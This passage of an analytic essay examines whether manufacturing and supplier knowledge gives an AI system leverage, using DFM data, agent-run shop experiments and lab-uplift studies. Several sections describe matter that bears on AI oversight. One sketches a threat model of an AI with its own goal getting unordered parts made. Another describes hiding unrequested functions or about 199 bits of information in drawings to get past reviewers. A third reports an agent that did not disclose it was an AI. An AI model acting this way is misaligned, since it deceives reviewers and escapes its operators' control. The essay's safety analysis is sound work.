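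Buying parts may also remain cheaper than making them. The second version of RepRap produces about 19 mL of finished plastic an hour, so the 1,110 mL of printed parts in one machine take about 58 hours. Printing the washers too would add hours, and a shop sells them for pennies. Jones and colleagues note that almost every species depends on others and very few can live on minerals alone, and they see little reason for a machine on Earth to be more self-sufficient. A fabricator's owners would save money by knowing which parts they can buy, unless the fabricator were extremely fast and cheap.

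### Suppliers as a check on what gets built

Every outside supplier can ask questions about the design it receives. Sierra Circuits had dozens of questions about Quilter's boards, and a shop that examines a drawing that closely might also notice that the product is dangerous or illegal. If one machine replaces all the suppliers, this check could disappear.

The check can be just as strong with fewer suppliers. Suppose 163 shops each make one part of an injector, and each has a 1% chance of recognizing what the part is for and objecting. If the shops judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.99¹⁶³, or about 81%. A single print shop would need an 81% chance of objecting to match this. That may be realistic, because the print shop receives the file for nearly the whole injector, while a shop that makes one washer learns almost nothing about it. If the customer owns the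 printer, the check is lost because no outsider sees the file.

Purchases of parts can also leave a trace. The designers of the RepRap 3D printer gave its plans away, and by 2010 they no longer controlled how people used them. They estimated from sales of electronics kits that at least 3,000 machines existed. A printer that made its own electronics would have left no such record. A universal fabricator would leave only records of feedstock and energy purchases, which might look much the same whether it was making brackets or weapons.

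A restricted design system would therefore need less institutional knowledge in a world with universal fabricators, but fewer people would be involved in turning its designs into objects. The fabricator's operators could restore a human check by setting it to run only files whose hashes a reviewer had approved. NASA's standard already identifies each approved build file by its hash. The reviewer would have to understand the design, though, and a file that describes a whole machine atom by atom could be much harder to judge than a drawing of a bracket.

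## Whether manufacturing knowledge gives an AI system leverage over the world

Suppliers can act as a check on new objects because few customers can make such objects without them. An AI system pursuing a goal of its own would likewise need help from people or machines outside the computer to make a part its operators had not ordered, and it isn't obvious how knowing the minimum flange length for 2.5 mm aluminum would get it that help. If such knowledge gives a system no leverage, the safety premise in the earlier argument fails, and a developer has little reason to keep screw catalogs out of the training data.

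### What leverage requires

The table lists what a system would need to get a bracket made and installed when no one has ordered it, and how much of that comes from knowledge of design for manufacturability (DFM).

| Requirement | Example | Does DFM knowledge supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | The system aims at something its operators did not ask for | No |
| Knowing what to ask for | A drawing that a shop can follow | Yes, mostly |
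| Knowing whom to ask | The name of a shop with a suitable press brake | Only if it includes facts about particular suppliers |
| A channel | An email account, a browser, or a person who passes on the drawing | No |
| Money or authority | A payment card or a manager's approval | No |
| Compliance | A shop that bends the part and someone who installs it | Partly, because shops accept a clean drawing more readily |

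The system needs all six, so its chance of success is a product:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

Each *p* is the chance that the system has one item in the table, given that it has all those above it. Suppose DFM knowledge raises *p*₂ from 0.1 to 0.9. For a system with no accounts and no money, the other five factors might multiply to 0.001, and *P* would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0009. For a system with a browser and a budget, they might multiply to 0.1, and *P* would rise from 0.01 to 0.09. The knowledge makes success nine times as likely for both systems, but the increase in *P* is a hundred times as large for the second.

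### Bolt sizes, supplier lists and models of buyers

A table of bolt sizes helps a system draw a hole that fits an M6 screw, but it doesn't identify any person or company and wouldn't help the system get an email account or a manager's approval.

A system that can send email could also use a map of named suppliers, with their machines, prices and contact details, to choose and contact a shop that can bend the part. A system that can't send messages couldn't use the map this way. The map would matter most to a system that can send messages but can't search the web, since one with a web browser could find many of the same shops itself.

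A model of how to persuade a buyer is much more dangerous than a bolt table, because people read every design system's designs and the reasons it gives for them. A system that could predict which justification a purchasing manager will accept could get an unnecessary order approved without having any money. It might also talk an operator into giving it an email account. Skill at persuasion can therefore raise several of the factors in the product at once, while a bolt table raises only one.

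Some commercial data, such as Xometry's customer-dependent quotes, falls between a supplier map and a model of a buyer.

### The safety positions applied to manufacturing data

The worry about manipulation in *Thoughts on Human Models* concerns psychological models of people, which clearly include the model of the buyer but not the bolt table. Kumar and Garrabrant add that if human modeling is a bad idea, developers should decide early to avoid it entirely. For manufacturing data, that would mean leaving out all customer histories and supplier negotiations.

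They also suggest that a system trained in a virtual environment is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people. Quilter's circuit-board system, which practiced on simulated layouts, is a modest example of this. People still set its limits, but it didn't have to read anything they had written about their work.

One danger Hubinger sees in STEM AI is that the system could develop harmful goals of its own. Deleting catalogs would not prevent this, but a system without knowledge of suppliers, a communication channel or money would have difficulty acting on such a goal.

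The other danger is that the technology the system designs makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer. The system needs no leverage for this, because its operators choose to build the technology. Manufacturing knowledge adds directly to this danger, because a design for a faster chip has little effect until a factory can make the chip. Withholding the knowledge would reduce the danger only by making the system less useful. Hubinger suggests focusing the system on technologies that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (copying a brain's workings into software), but doubts whether this would be possible or would help.

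Kumar and Garrabrant have a related concern about powerful systems that solve technical problems without encoding human values. Giving such a system to everyone, or to a few people, would not obviously lead to a future in which those values prevail. A bolt table affects that outcome only by helping the system's users build what they have already decided to build.

Some writers on AI safety forums are less worried about technology as a subject for AI. One argued that technology is reasonably safe in the same way as the board game Go, which a program can play at any level of skill without becoming dangerous. The writer thought developers might also be able to include the economy without causing harm, but that politics and social life were probably too risky.

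Another participant replied that designing a faster processor requires detailed knowledge of existing chip factories. People would also expect a fully general system to design new factories, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The participant contrasted the relaxed view with a much stricter proposal, which would allow only training data that would be equally likely in a universe where octopus-like beings had built AI and atoms followed different laws. That rule would exclude the M6 thread but also the strength of aluminum, so a system trained under it could not design the bracket.

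The tasks listed in the reply support a narrower boundary. Designing the processor takes knowledge of what factories can make, while buying land and negotiating take knowledge of particular people and organizations. A developer could have the system do the design work and leave the negotiations to staff.

### A design as a channel

One weakness of the comparison with Go is that people build what a design system draws, whereas a Go program's moves stay on the board. Even a design system without email or money can therefore affect the world, because its operators pay for the part, send the drawing to a shop and install the result. The system could draw a circuit board or a machine with a function that nobody asked for, just as Hubinger's confined system could build a second model.

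To exploit this, a system would need a goal, a good idea of what the object would do after installation, and a way to get the extra function past reviewers. DFM knowledge could help it avoid attention, because a design that follows all the factory's rules prompts fewer questions. Factories ask about designs they have trouble making, as Sierra Circuits did in its 58 findings on Quilter's boards, and every question gives somebody a reason to look at the design again. However, a reviewer checking the width of a copper trace would probably notice a hidden function only by luck.

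Manufacturing limits can also leave the system less room to hide information. Suppose a drawing has 30 dimensions, and each could take any of 100 values without affecting how well the part works. The system could then hide 30 × log₂ 100 ≈ 199 bits in them, about as much as 25 characters of plain text. If separate software converts every dimension to one of four suitable stock sizes, the limit falls to 60 bits. Conversion would not remove an extra component, though, so a reviewer would still have to check what each component is for.

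Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits implies that reviewers' approval is better evidence of a sound design if the system has never modeled the reviewers. The objection is therefore most serious for a system that understands both manufacturing and people. It still applies to some extent to a restricted design system, because reviewers can miss a harmful feature in a complicated design even if the system doesn't try to deceive them.

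### AI agents that run shops

General-purpose AI agents already buy from real suppliers, and these cases show where the other requirements for leverage come from. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs built the equipment and software and stocked the shelves. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, Claudius used web search to find suppliers of specialty items that employees requested, but the shop lost money.

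For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and provided software for tracking suppliers and orders and a browser for comparing prices and delivery terms. Claudius became much better at finding goods, setting profitable prices and completing sales. Another agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and stress balls. Anthropic had not trained a model specifically for shopkeeping, so these abilities came from general training, tools and instructions. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer.

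The company withheld a payment interface so that Claudius had to consult a person before buying anything. This was sensible because the agents were easy to mislead. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and the agent acting as its chief executive were ready to go ahead before another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The models may well have encountered the law in training, but like the models that recommended titanium for cheap products, they didn't apply what they had learned.

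In the shop, it was also mostly the employees who persuaded Claudius. They talked it into bad deals, and one convinced it that a colleague had won an election to run the business. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. So Claudius could find suppliers and arrange orders without being good at manipulating anyone, although this is weak evidence of how persuasive later models are.

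Andon Labs later opened shops and cafés in which AI agents make the decisions. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. To staff a café, the lead agent advertised a job, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. But Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer, so the agent's authority to hire came from the company. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post by the AI agent that runs a San Francisco shop, describes contacting vendors and ordering stock mostly without human input. The post is weak evidence of the agent's independence because the agent wrote it, and it also describes consulting a "Board" when tools fail or the strategy is unclear.

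An agent can have nearly everything in the table and still lack practical knowledge. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The agent had a channel, money and suppliers who filled its orders, but it didn't know what to order. A restricted design system, by contrast, could specify a part correctly but would have no way to buy it.

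Another Andon Labs experiment suggests that an AI agent can get people to follow its instructions by paying them, even if it isn't very persuasive. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* (2026) describes an agent called Bengt, which the company gave a computer with full internet access, a phone and a camera. Told to get a gym assembled, Bengt hired a worker online, gave instructions by phone, watched the work through the camera and paid ten times the minimum wage. It didn't disclose that it was an AI, but the worker had guessed from its voice. The worker had no complaints and said the booking was easy and the payment fast.

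### Agents that order manufactured parts

Fabricators have begun to publish the technical detail that AI agents need to order custom parts. SendCutSend's *LLM Specs* consists of an ordering guide, a catalog and a file of engineering limits, all updated daily. The files cover 178 materials and include stock status, bend radii, *K* values and minimum flange lengths. An agent without prior knowledge of press brakes could learn from these files that the 10 mm lip on the bracket is too short.

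Leaving numbers such as flange lengths out of the training data would provide little protection if an agent has web access, and a system without web access or any other channel would gain little leverage from having them. Learning these numbers in training matters more when a model's access is limited in some unusual way, for example if it can send drawings to a shop but can't read the shop's website.

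Automated ordering also reduces how much an agent has to know about people, because nobody has to negotiate. According to SendCutSend's guide, a customer can upload a file, pick a material and any extra services, and see a price without logging in. Placing the order still requires an account and a payment, and SendCutSend asks agents not to automate checkout without the user's explicit authorization. An agent could ignore that request, but it could not complete the order without a password and a payment card.

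People may still review the order after payment. *Autodesk Opens Fusion to AI Agents as SendCutSend Banks $110 Million* (2026), an article on a trade blog, reports that staff at SendCutSend and Xometry check customers' files at this stage and contact them about parts the shop can't make. If software took over this review, an agent would get answers faster, but fewer people would see the design.

*Home Hardware, Part 1* (jessfraz, September 2026) describes using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to design circuit boards and wall-mounted displays for a home-electronics project. While working through a written list of goals, Codex drafted emails to display manufacturers, which the instructions hadn't asked for. It could not send them without approval. The owner approved them the next morning, and the manufacturers in China replied almost immediately.

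The emails suggest that contacting suppliers can be a natural intermediate step for an agent with a design task, and that suppliers will answer. They aren't evidence of a harmful goal, because they served the owner's project. The approval step kept the owner in control. Codex was also useful for checking datasheets, stock and substitute parts, but it placed the USB-C and Ethernet connectors facing into the board. The owner noticed the mistake in a picture before ordering the first two boards.

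Other companies divide the work in a similar way:

- Autodesk's *COOLORANGE brings ERP context to manufacturing design with the powerGate ERP Connector* (2026) describes software that lets an AI assistant check stock and lead times, and start a purchasing request if someone approves.
- Lam (2026), in *How to Order Coffee through Claude Code*, describes a payment service from Stripe in which an agent requests permission to pay a particular retailer and the user approves or denies it.
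- Stanciuc (2026), in *Everful raises $48.5M for AI agents that source products from factories*, reports on a company whose agents find factories and handle orders for retailers in more than 60 countries.

All these agents use general models, which learned about people and businesses from large amounts of text. Developers and customers gave them email accounts, browsers and money. The cases show that an agent with broad training and the right tools can get things made, but not how much of this a restricted design system could do with the same tools.

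### Know-how that drawings leave out

A complete drawing and a willing supplier may not be enough to make a part, because the work can also require tacit know-how. This is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognizing from the sound of a cutter that it is about to break.

The F-1 rocket engine, five of which powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, is a well-known example. In 2012 and 2013, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center took apart a surviving F-1 and test-fired its gas generator, which drives the fuel pump. NASA still had the original drawings, but workers in the 1960s had built the engines largely by hand and made adjustments that the drawings didn't fully record, so the engineers scanned the parts to make new computer models. An AI system trained only on the drawings would also have lacked full information about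 those adjustments.

Biology laboratories also depend heavily on tacit know-how. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to AI models helps novices carry out laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete standard procedures. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

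Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, which also fell just short of significance. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

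Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle equipment. The models' advice about materials was also unreliable. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner, but were about as likely as the others to request the right materials. The trial provided the laboratory and its supplies, so it didn't test whether AI could help someone obtain them.

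Results were better on a computer, where access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to more than 17% (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). But models can sometimes help with physical work too. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts attempted tasks with a four-legged robot. The team with Claude got more done, and faster, than the team without it. Operating a robot involves a lot of programming, which may explain some of the difference from the laboratory trial.

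In manufacturing, the laboratory results apply mainly to people who try to make something themselves. A customer who sends the bracket to a professional shop doesn't need a machinist's skill, because the shop already has it. Someone who avoids professionals, perhaps because they might object to the product, would have to acquire that skill, and mid-2025 models would probably not have supplied it. The need for tacit know-how therefore helps preserve suppliers' role as a check on what gets made.

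Stronger models could weaken this barrier. Hong and colleagues caution that their results are not an estimate of the worst case. Their trial was too small to detect moderate improvements reliably, partly because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. The models often got technical details wrong, and newer models make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at asking for help; 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

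Better tools could matter as much as better models. Hong and colleagues mention augmented reality, which could show instructions over a user's view of the workbench, and software that automates laboratory work. Bengt already used a camera to watch a worker assemble gym equipment and gave instructions by phone, though that task takes much less skill than growing cells or welding a rocket engine.
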